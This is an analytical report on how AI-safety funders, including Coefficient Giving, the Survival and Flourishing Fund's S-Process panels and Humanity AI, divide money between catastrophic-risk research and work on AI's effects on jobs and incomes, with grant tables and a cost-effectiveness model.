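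The economists could reword their proposal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that falling wages could lead to a permanent loss of human control, so the economists could honestly present a plan to measure AI's share of the economy as work on catastrophic risk. Whether that counts as "directly related" is debatable. The new wording would probably change the project too, because a team that has promised to study loss of control will have less time for wage insurance. Many economists would read the notice and not apply, so a count of rejected submissions would miss them.

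Founders can also reach Project Tailwind through talent scouts, referral bounties and pitch events, and Coefficient Giving expects many of its best leads to come that way. Scouts can use their judgment about borderline ideas, but they too are looking for people to work on catastrophic risk.

In an earlier call for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving had already warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. It asked for work in six subject areas to make those outcomes less likely.

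The Survival and Flourishing Fund has worded some of its calls quite differently. Since 2024, it has run Freedom and Fairness tracks alongside its Main Track. For the Freedom Track, it asked how to prevent concentrations of authority in governments, corporations or elsewhere. For the 2026 Fairness Track, it asked how to use AI to "empower the disempowered" and warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power among a privileged few. The economists could answer that call without mentioning extinction.

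The Survival and Flourishing Fund created tracks for freedom and fairness because it thinks that people associate fairness with the left and freedom with the right, so a panel seeking bipartisan consensus may neglect both. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one where "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund supports both values for their own sake, but also considers them an indispensable step toward reducing future risks to humanity. Through the Fairness Track, it is therefore trying to make room for distribution within an existential-risk agenda, whereas the AI Now Institute sees corporate power itself as the main problem.

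### The evaluators

Evaluators bring their own priorities. Mowshowitz (2025), who had evaluated applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three rounds, described in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* how he chose among them. He was most interested in groups helping to prevent AI from killing everyone. He most valued organisations that influence the AI policies of companies or governments, and he also valued unconventional technical research. He gave low priority to training and talent development, partly because he expected other evaluators to cover it.

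Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours but still could not investigate every promising application seriously, so he relied on heuristics. Most evaluators are short of time, which probably puts unfamiliar projects at a disadvantage. Someone who has read fifty alignment proposals can judge the next one quickly, but would need to learn some labour economics before judging a trial of wage insurance.

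Mowshowitz says that Jaan Tallinn set up the fund largely to have others make donation decisions, so that people he met wouldn't treat him as a fundraising target. Tallinn still publishes his priorities and decides how much to rely on each evaluator. His priorities include liability laws, off-switches and "speed limits" for AI, as well as AI healthcare technology and other positive uses.

Lightcone Commons, a newer platform built on the same methods, lets funders simulate where their money would go if they followed a particular evaluator's advice, before they commit any. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders allocate through them. This rewards good judgment if funders can recognise it, but it also rewards evaluators for seeing the problem as the funders do. Economists might struggle to attract funders on this platform. The fifteen evaluators whom Manifund listed in November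 2026 included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But funders can also bring in their own evaluators, so a donor who cared about jobs could recruit a labour economist.

### Value divided by funding

If an evaluator does want to compare the economists' study with a piece of alignment research, a common method is to score the problem each addresses on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, which determines how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

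The calculation becomes very simple if returns to funding are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of funding does the same amount of good. Let F be a problem's present yearly funding, and let V be the value a funder places on it, with importance and tractability combined. The total good done is then

V × ln(F) + a constant,

and the good done by one more dollar is the derivative of that expression, V/F. A problem with ten times the funding has to be worth ten times as much to the funder before the next dollar does equal good there.

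In the following hypothetical, two funders agree on how much money each problem receives but disagree about V. Each funder's V is in arbitrary units, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Hypothetical | Alignment research | Job-loss research | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present funding, F | $500 million | $50 million | |
| Funder A's V | 100 | 5 | |
| Funder A's V/F, per $1 million | 0.20 | 0.10 | Alignment |
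| Funder B's V | 20 | 10 | |
| Funder B's V/F, per $1 million | 0.04 | 0.20 | Job loss |

Alignment research has ten times the funding of job-loss research, so a funder will choose it if they value it more than ten times as highly. Funder A values it twenty times as highly and gives to alignment, while Funder B values it only twice as highly and gives to job-loss research.

Funder B still thinks alignment is the more important problem, but someone who looked only at B's grants would probably conclude the opposite. Inferring a funder's priorities from its grants is therefore risky. Both funders' preferences would also change as they spent money. Funder A would put another $500 million into alignment before the next dollar did as much good in job-loss research. Funder B would put $200 million into job-loss research before the next dollar did as much good in alignment.

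Funders may not agree on F either. Suppose governments in this hypothetical spend $5 billion a year on retraining. A funder who regards AI job losses as ordinary unemployment would count that money, raising F for job loss from $50 million to just over $5 billion. If Funder B counted it, B's score for job loss would fall to about 0.002, and B would switch to alignment without changing either V. A funder who thinks AI job losses need a new kind of research would leave the retraining money out. Funders could also disagree about whether to count AI companies' own safety spending in the alignment total. A problem frame can therefore affect neglectedness as well as importance, even though neglectedness looks like a plain matter of fact.

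The logarithmic assumption also fails at the extremes. At zero funding V/F is infinite, so any unfunded problem would rank above every funded one. Some work needs a minimum sum to achieve anything, so half the money for a trial of wage insurance may produce no result. V/F also ranks problems rather than projects, so a weak alignment proposal gets the same score as a strong one. It is more useful for deciding where to look for grants than for choosing between applications.

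Another method is to set a bar that every grant has to clear. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an explanation of one such bar by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving. The funder's global health and wellbeing teams want each dollar to produce 1,000 units of benefit, which they call CG$1,000. Matthews applied this to the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports to American vessels and a favourite target of the abundance movement. He estimated that the bar would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the law ten years early, which implies that early repeal would produce a benefit of about CG$170 billion.

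With a bar, each project only has to meet a minimum cost-effectiveness, so nobody has to decide how a shipping law compares with extinction. The funder's values still matter when someone converts the benefits into CG$ and when someone sets the bar. The conversion is harder for a worker's loss of status or bargaining power than for a lower shipping bill. Coefficient Giving recently lowered its bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000, so a project half as cost-effective as the old minimum can now qualify.

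### How the S-Process works

Most funders publish only their final decisions, so outsiders can't see what different evaluators would have done with the same applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides the best data on these differences. Its Main, Freedom and Fairness panels can all judge every eligible application, and the fund publishes how much each panel recommended for each organisation.

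It calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and the method works as follows.

1. An organisation fills in one application, which also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant. This is a fast grant that any of about 40 trusted people can approve from a personal budget of $400,000–500,000. Receiving one guarantees the organisation a place in the round.
2. Each evaluator gives an application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the organisation has already received. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
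3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values giving the next dollar through each of them.
5. Software simulates spending the money in small slices. Each slice goes to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point, and then to the application that this evaluator values most. The software updates the curves and repeats the step until the money runs out.
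6. The funder can make some final adjustments.

The software also simulates an extra evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight.

Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That percentage doesn't show how many applicants failed to get one. The people who approve these grants are chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund, and they consider his priorities as well as their own reasoning. All three panels therefore choose from a pool that these people have already narrowed.

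The fund says the S-Process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. In a majority vote, one labour economist among twelve evaluators would lose to eleven alignment researchers. In the S-Process, the economist alone could get the wage study funded, provided Tallinn allocated enough money based on the economist's recommendations. Appointing even one evaluator with a different view of the problem can therefore change which projects get funded.

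### Three panels, one pool of applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations for the 2025 round. Manifund has collected the totals for 2026. Each year the Main panel had six evaluators and the other two panels had three each.

| Panel | 2025 estimate | 2025 recommended | 2026 estimate | 2026 recommended |
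|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12m | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | $2–4m | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness | $2–4m | $1.8m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic average | none | $3.58m | none | $10.40m |

In 2025 the Freedom and Fairness panels were the same size and had the same expected budget, but the Freedom panel recommended almost eight times as much funding. Tallinn's curves determined how much money went through each evaluator, so the totals reflect his confidence in the evaluators as well as their enthusiasm.

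The recommendations for individual organisations are more informative. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, received $46,000 from the Main panel, $1.561 million from Freedom and nothing from Fairness. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy and trains people to work on it, received nothing from Main, $7,000 from Freedom and $318,000 from Fairness. If either special panel had made all the recommendations, one of these organisations would have done very well and the other would have received almost nothing.

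MIRI's result can be explained by recusals rather than frames. Two of the six Main evaluators were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president. S-Process evaluators must recuse themselves from decisions about organisations to which they have close ties, so at most four Main evaluators could have funded MIRI. The Main panel's $46,000 is therefore poor evidence that people with a general concern for survival thought little of MIRI.

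A panel's name is also an unreliable guide to its members' views. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom panel, but his stated priority was keeping AI from killing everyone. That panel's support for MIRI could easily reflect the existential-risk agenda, with no special concern for freedom. The panels also went well beyond the applications meant for them. Applications flagged for freedom, including those flagged for both values, received $11.82 million from all sources combined. The Freedom panel alone recommended $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of its money went to organisations whose applications weren't flagged for freedom.

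The order in which evaluators fund projects can also produce large differences between evaluators who agree. Suppose Xavier and Yasmin both value the first dollar to a charity at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. Xavier begins with another project that he scores at 12, while Yasmin begins with the charity. By the time Xavier has finished, Yasmin has given the charity $150,000, and both would value another dollar there at 2.5 points. So Xavier funds a different project that he scores at 3. The published table would show $150,000 to the charity from Yasmin and $0 from Xavier.

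Something similar may have happened to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference venue. Mowshowitz calls it his "clear number one" among the organisations he reviewed, but the Freedom panel recommended only $26,000 for it, while the Main panel recommended $1.245 million. Mowshowitz has ties to Lightcone and says he has a conflict of interest, which may explain the small sum. The other Freedom evaluators would also have seen less need to fund Lightcone because of the Main panel's money.

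GovAI is harder to explain away, because it received $431,000 from the synthetic average, more than from any panel. An average can be high because many evaluators like an organisation moderately or because a few like it very much, so the Main evaluators may have thought GovAI worthwhile but not their best use of money. In that case, they ranked it differently from the Fairness evaluators but didn't disagree about whether it did good work. The Fairness panel's $318,000 would also have reduced the need for the Main evaluators to contribute.

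Three organisations received money from the Fairness panel but not from any other evaluator or the synthetic average: the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University ($170,000), and a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a cybersecurity centre ($141,000). These are the grants most likely to have depended on having a Fairness panel, although another evaluator might have funded them if the panel had not. They total $506,000, or about 1.5 percent of the round.

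None of the Fairness panel's six largest recommendations went to a group that works mainly on jobs or incomes. Perhaps no strong group of that kind applied. An organisation that studies employment might not think to apply to a fund whose purpose is the survival of sentient life, however one of its tracks is worded.

Some of the differences in grant size come from the fund's rules. Applicants could accept part of their money as a matching pledge, which the fund would pay only if they raised money elsewhere, and those who accepted got a boost in the evaluation. MIRI's $1.607 million included a $1.392 million pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar. GovAI accepted $696,000 of its $756,000 as a pledge of only 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect the full amount.

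The size of the budget also affects how grants compare. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated the effect of adding $5 million or $15 million. It used Tallinn's existing curves for the first $5 million and divided the next $10 million among evaluators in proportion to his preferences. With $15 million more, MIRI would have received only another $160,000, while METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would have received another $1.21 million on top of its original $548,000, almost catching up with MIRI. MIRI's original recommended grant was three times the size of METR's largely because of where the money ran out.

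The curves would be much better evidence than the final grants. Evaluators may publish their own inputs, including the first versions they entered, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and colleagues' anonymity. Comparing those first versions would show what each evaluator thought of MIRI and GovAI before the discussions and before the simulation had given either organization any money.

### From 2024 to 2026

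The Freedom panel's share of recommendations grew from 17 percent in 2024, the first year of the three tracks, to 41 percent in 2025. The 2024 share was about $3.4 million of $19.4 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Nell Watson and Mowshowitz as Freedom evaluators, and both served on the panel again in 2025, so a complete change of evaluators can't explain the increase. The applications may have suited the panel better, its third member may have made a difference, or Tallinn may have decided to rely on the panel more.

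In the 2026 round, the Freedom panel recommended almost half of the funding, nearly eight times the upper end of its expected budget. The Main panel had twice as many evaluators but recommended less than half as much as Freedom, and less than it had the year before. The Fairness panel more than quadrupled its total, and its share of the round rose from 5 to 13 percent.

These changes are harder to interpret because the funders changed too. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2024 and 2025 rounds, but in 2026 he gave $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz supplied almost half the money. The Fairness panel may have grown because Moskovitz favoured its evaluators, because the applications were better or because the evaluators were more persuasive. The published totals don't separate these possibilities.

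The 2026 figures also leave out some applications that evaluators recommended. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organises the rounds, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that it had not gone ahead with some of the recommended applications, and that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. A panel that favoured confrontational campaigners could therefore have lost more of its choices than one that favoured academics.

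The company asked nine outside organisations to review 30–35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group FAR AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Their opinions were not binding, although the company at first mistakenly told evaluators that the group could approve or veto grants. It chose the nine from organisations it had previously worked with or recommended for funding. FAR AI, for example, received a recommendation of $919,000 in 2025. An applicant with an unfamiliar view of the problem could therefore persuade an evaluator and still face a review by established grantees. The company expects to refuse more AI grants, and to consult these organisations more often, if "AI-related chaos" increases.

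## Grants from funders that start from catastrophic risk

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects its total for 2026 to pass $1 billion.

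The 2026 figure is a forecast, and Coefficient Giving was much less sure of it earlier in the year. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. By September its AI giving was on course to triple. Staff had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and they also expected a wave of new donors, whose money would achieve little without organisations ready to spend it.

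Funding for technical research grew fastest in 2025. Berger says it more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If his figures and the September totals use the same boundaries, funding for the rest of the portfolio grew from $122 million to $194 million, about 60 percent. He explains that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, so it was now limited more by a shortage of money and talent than by a lack of ideas.

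### Three totals for one year

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety giving at $409 million, $58 million more than the funder's own figure. It got this total by adding up two public grant lists on 15 October 2026. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund, the main AI fund, listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million. The GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, listed 43 grants worth $85.0 million.

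The funder's $351 million falls between the main fund's total and the combined total. The figures would match if all of the main fund counted as AI safety, along with about $27 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund or unlisted grants. But Coefficient Giving mentions technical safety, security and field-building when describing the $351 million, and not policy, which its AI programme also funds. If the total excludes policy, more than $27 million must come from outside the main fund's list.

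The grant counts don't match either. Berger counts more than 200 technical safety grants for 2025, but the main fund lists only 189 grants of all kinds. Either the list is incomplete or some technical grants went through another fund.

The gap is far wider for 2026. By mid-October the two lists showed $286.9 million, or about $527 million with the three large grants that Manifund found missing (to Resolution, Redwood Research and an institute for mathematicians). The other half or so of the expected $1 billion was either unlisted or uncommitted at that point, so nobody outside the funder can yet sort it by purpose.

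### What the grants pay for

The table below sorts 33 grants from two samples. The first is a page of 25 grants published by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The page is undated, but several titles contain "2025" or "February 2025", so it probably dates from early that year. The second is eight other grants from 2025 and 2026 whose purpose the funder or recipient has described. General support has its own row, for the reasons given earlier.

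| Purpose | Early 2025 page: grants | Early 2025 page: amount | Eight other grants: number | Eight other grants: amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment and safety research | 5 | $2.4m | 4 | $259.1m |
| Evaluation, benchmarks and audits | 5 | $1.4m | 0 | $0 |
| Policy | 4 | $8.6m | 0 | $0 |
| Field-building | 6 | $1.7m | 2 | $11.0m |
| Economics | 1 | $3.6m | 0 | $0 |
| General support | 4 | $10.3m | 2 | $93.6m |
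| Total | 25 | $27.9m | 8 | $363.7m |

Four of the eight grants date from 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records $28.7 million over three years for the research group FAR.AI, mainly to expand its technical team. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records about $1 million for a training course. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 for making AI systems safer and more reliable. BlueDot received the fourth grant, $25.6 million in general support. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the mathematicians' institute date from 2026.

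Neither sample is random. The first contains mostly small grants, and one of its technical grants has no stated amount. The second is skewed towards grants large enough for somebody to announce. FAR.AI's grant alone was larger than all 25 grants on the early page combined, so the number of grants is a poor guide to where the money went.

Some of the coding is debatable too. Redwood's grant counts as technical because Coefficient Giving describes it as a way to scale up a technical lab's work, but it could reasonably be classed as general support. That would lower technical research from 71 to 52 percent of the second sample. On the early page, a grant for cryptographic methods of auditing AI systems could count as technical research instead of evaluation.

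Policy grants on the early page totalled more than three times as much as technical research grants. They funded an AI governance centre at Oxford, work on export controls for AI chips, and two groups that campaign on global catastrophic risks. None of their titles mentions jobs, discrimination or corporate power. The only grant with an economic purpose was $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on "AI Trends and Impacts". The title doesn't make clear whether the research is about workers' incomes or how fast AI is improving.

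Several recipients depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for FAR.AI's 2025 funding commitments. Coefficient Giving's September grant was $28.7 million, so unless the total was well above $30 million, the other four supplied very little of it. A research group that relies this much on one funder can't easily move to a problem that the funder considers marginal.

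### Resolution

Resolution's $160 million is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made, and slightly more than the funder gave to technical safety in all of 2025. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it is about four times what Elon Musk donated to OpenAI when OpenAI was a new nonprofit.

The recipient, Resolution, was about a month old. It brought together researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, and from Timaeus, a small lab that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. The early 2025 page lists a $1.6 million grant to Timaeus for operating expenses. Within about eighteen months, its researchers were sharing in a grant a hundred times larger.

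An AI system can pass every test that researchers think of and still behave badly in a situation they overlooked, so Resolution wants stronger grounds for trusting a system than good test results. It hopes that theory, combined with careful experiments, can provide them, and it plans to use AI systems to do part of the theoretical work. It argues that the best models can now make real progress on such problems, and that theory offers more reliable ways to check an answer than pursuing higher test scores does.

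According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The money will pay for researchers, at salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, and for computing, though not for training large models. Resolution will regrant some of the base grant to other alignment researchers, which is another way the same money could be counted twice.

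Resolution expects that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and wants alignment research to keep pace with the companies building it. Its announcement doesn't discuss jobs, incomes or who would control an aligned superintelligence. This fits the alignment-first plan that MacAskill and Moorhouse found tempting. But the grant also allows for failure, because Resolution promises to look for evidence that alignment is hard, which could help people campaigning for limits on AI more than those building it.

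The funder approved the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up his institute took 12 days. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Moving faster makes sense if transformative AI is close. It probably helps applicants whose field the grantmaker already knows, since there is less time to learn an unfamiliar one.

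### How economics enters the portfolio

Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI is the clearest example of economic research funded from a portfolio focused on catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving said the money would help Epoch roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on benchmarks and data, and add programmes on the economics of AI. It values Epoch as "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI".

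The size of the increase is easy to check because Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists what it has received. Between June 2022 and July 2026, Coefficient Giving's listed contributions came to about $25 million. In October 2026 Epoch added $22.7 million, which is one third of the renewal and almost as much as the previous four years combined. (The two organisations' records don't agree perfectly. The early 2025 page includes a $4,132,488 grant labelled "General Support (2025)", while Epoch dates a contribution of exactly that amount to April 2024.)

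*Making sense of AI* describes Epoch AI's existing research on what would happen if AI automated remote work, and its models of how AI development affects the economy. A funder worried about catastrophe has good reason to pay for this work, even if it has no plans to help displaced workers, because economic data is useful as an early warning. If AI starts replacing workers quickly or raising economic growth, transformative AI may be closer than the funder thought, and it may want to spend faster.

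The same data could serve other agendas. Epoch is well placed to attempt the economic measurements that Kulveit and colleagues want, and an economist who favours higher taxes on AI companies could use the results. But Epoch doesn't lobby or make policy recommendations, so its grant won't pay for a campaign for such taxes. Measuring job losses also doesn't test whether wage insurance or retraining works.

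Epoch lists the October contribution as general support, and neither organisation says how much will go to economics. The table sorts funding by stated purpose, so it puts all $68 million in the general-support row and understates economics by an unknown amount. If 10 percent went to economics, that would be $6.8 million over three years, nearly twice the MIT grant.

### The Abundance and Growth Fund

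The same grantmaker runs a separate fund for people who think the main problem is scarcity. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) promised at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, put in $60 million. Patrick Collison, a founder of Stripe, and other donors matched it.

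Coefficient Giving says the fund's areas include science, innovation, clinical trials, housing, energy and state capacity (the government's ability to carry out its decisions). The organisation's longest record is in housing. Berger says it was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding. He credits its grantees with leading the way to zoning reforms in New York and California that he expects to enable hundreds of thousands of new homes.

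None of the named areas is AI safety. State capacity comes closest, since a government that struggles to hire engineers will also struggle to test AI models. Watney relies on this connection when he links the fund to AI policy. But a grant to speed up building permits belongs under growth, based on its stated purpose, rather than under safety, even if a better-run government might one day regulate AI well.

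The balance has also changed quickly since the fund's launch. The fund's $120 million averages $40 million a year. When Coefficient Giving announced the fund in March 2025, its latest full-year figure for AI safety was $168 million, about four times that average, and the expected figure for 2026 is 25 times the average.

Collison and the other outside donors chose to support growth, and their money was presumably never available for alignment, so having separate funds doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving ranks the problems by formula. With the money it can move, Berger says the organisation has tried to make an extra dollar do about the same good "within and sometimes across cause areas". It still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but he wants staff to think less about such trade-offs as budgets grow, and more about taking on large problems. Staff may therefore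 compare the funds less often just as the AI budget grows faster than the others.

The division also makes some problems hard to assign to a fund. If AI replaced the staff of a call centre, a proposal to help the workers would fit neither the AI fund nor the Abundance and Growth Fund. The first would take a proposal to make the AI system safer, and the second would take one to build cheaper housing nearby.

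If the call centre is in Manila, the best match is the funding call on global health and AI. Mousa (2026), in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, presents it as a way for global health funders to stop assuming that the future will resemble the past. She runs the call from the team that chooses causes for the funder's health programmes, and asks for measurable improvements in people's health and economic outcomes. Technion's university notice about the call, *Coefficient Giving* (2026), gives the example of a programme to help emerging economies withstand AI's disruption of their labour markets.

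If the call centre is in Ohio, its workers have a weaker claim under the global health call, which pays particular attention to the world's poor. That priority is defensible, since a dollar helps more in a poorer country. But it leaves a funder that expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety with no obvious place for a project about American job losses. Even if all $10–30 million of the global health call went to distribution, it would equal 1 to 3 percent of $1 billion.

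### Smaller funders

Several other funders start from catastrophic risk, and some have broadened their idea of what could go wrong. The 2026 amounts below come from Manifund's bulletin and are plans or estimates, not records of money paid.

| Funder | 2026 amount | Basis for the amount | Wider concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | Target on a hiring page since taken down | AI welfare |
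| Macroscopic | Up to $100m | Its plan for all its causes | AI welfare; cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100m | Its plan; over $60m raised by August | International cooperation; possibly oversight of AI companies |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | About $10m | Manifund's estimate | Concentration of power; gradual effects on people |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4m | Manifund's estimate | Post-AGI governance; AI welfare |

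AI welfare means the interests that AI systems might have if they were conscious. Longview has run a private fund for work on digital minds, though it no longer has a public page. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, names AI welfare as one of three priorities within AI safety. Manifund's table probably overstates Macroscopic's AI giving, because its "up to $100 million" also covers animal welfare and support for reason and democracy.

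Post-AGI governance means deciding how to run society once AI can do most of the work that people do. EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, makes it part of the Transformative AI Fund's main remit, along with technical safety. It expects AI welfare and work on what would make a future flourish to be a small minority of grants. The fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, starting with a seed grant of about $1 million, and usually gives less than $150,000 at a time. It had not published any grants by the start of November, so its remit shows only what it plans to fund.

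GTR, the German fund that Jan Beckers finances, has the agenda closest to the concerns in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its listed topics include the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Astralis focuses on AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe, and is considering work on the oversight of AI companies.

None of the five funders lists wages or employment among its priorities, although post-AGI governance could include both. Three of them support work on the welfare of AI systems. These funders look for problems that could be enormous and that almost nobody else funds, and AI welfare fits that description much better than unemployment does.

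The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception. Manifund reports that the institute's programme for online video makers and other creators now prioritises content about the industry's "race-to-replace", as well as loss of control. These grants fund public campaigning about AI replacing people, but not support for those who are replaced.

Estimates for the less open funders can be very rough. In its bulletin, Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donors' money for urgent projects, to give $40 million in 2026, but Manifund's grants database puts the figure at $25 million. Manifund warns that such totals are best guesses and that AI assigned most of the database's cause labels, so anyone using the database to compare funding for alignment and distribution should check the larger grants by hand.

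### Are others better placed to pay?

A funder that starts from catastrophic risk, if criticized for neglecting distribution, can reply that others are better placed to pay for that work. Coefficient Giving's criteria for choosing causes imply this reply, though they aren't specifically about AI and jobs. According to the wiki article *Coefficient Giving*, the funder judges neglectedness by considering what others already provide, "especially other major philanthropists".

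The reply is convincing for income support, because only governments can replace wages on a large scale. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so $1 billion would give each of them about $6. Other philanthropists are also paying for work on jobs, including the ten foundations in Humanity AI and the donors to Gina Raimondo's retraining nonprofit.

The argument is less convincing for research. A foundation can easily afford a $2 million trial of wage insurance, and the results could influence how a government spends billions. Coefficient Giving has sought this kind of leverage before, through small early grants to housing campaigners who wanted large reforms. The existence of unemployment offices doesn't show that anyone has tested what to do if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

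Coefficient Giving sometimes funds a field even when richer funders are already there. Governments and other large donors spend heavily on global health, yet EA Funds reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. That is about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety. Given this spending, the organisation can't fairly be accused of indifference to poverty. A fairer criticism is that it spends very little on how AI might change who is poor.

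Alignment also becomes less neglected as its funding grows, which weakens the case for prioritizing it. Under the logarithmic model described earlier, if Coefficient Giving were the only funder, raising its yearly commitments from $168 million to $1 billion would cut the value of the next dollar to about a sixth of its 2024 level. Alignment would then have to seem about six times as valuable as before to justify the same priority.

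The funder might well think it does. Its staff now believe transformative AI is closer than they once thought, and that better models have made safety research more productive. Resolution adds that nonprofits still have far less money than the companies building the most advanced systems. By that comparison, alignment remains badly underfunded, even though its philanthropic budget has grown sixfold in two years.

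## Grants for jobs, income and public accountability

Coefficient Giving can reasonably leave AI's effects on jobs to other funders only if those funders pay for the work. The obvious candidates are Humanity AI, which has pledged $500 million; Anthropic, which has promised $200 million for economic research; and the OpenAI Foundation, which has promised $250 million for what it calls economic futures. Together they come to $950 million, close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 alone. But Humanity AI's pledge is spread over five years and covers much besides jobs, and the other two funders announced no end date for theirs.

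The hypothetical economists who want $2 million to track AI job losses and test wage insurance would get a different answer from each.

### Humanity AI's first grants

The ten members of Humanity AI are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. When Humanity AI launched in October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation listed five issue areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and economy, and security. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of them. A member could therefore meet this requirement without funding anything on jobs, and several members are best known for supporting the arts or education.

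The Chronicle of Philanthropy says the coalition aims to loosen wealthy AI developers' control over the technology. This aim puts the coalition in the public-accountability branch of the governance agenda. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the coalition's pooled fund. Members also make grants from their own budgets and call these grants "aligned".

In May 2026 Humanity AI announced more than $18 million from the pooled fund, with $10 million set aside for an open call that hadn't started and $8 million for the first grantees. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for nine organisations and $3 million for a project called AI Civics, a total of $7.5 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also lists a tenth organisation, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, which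 brings the total to $8 million. Ford's count of 12 grantees matches its list if it includes the two organisations running AI Civics, Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America.

The table sorts the grants by the purposes in Ford's list.

| Main purpose | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public voice in decisions about AI | AI Civics; Distributed AI Research Institute | $3.5m |
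| Accountability and civil rights | AI Now Institute; Center for Democracy and Technology; Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $1.5m |
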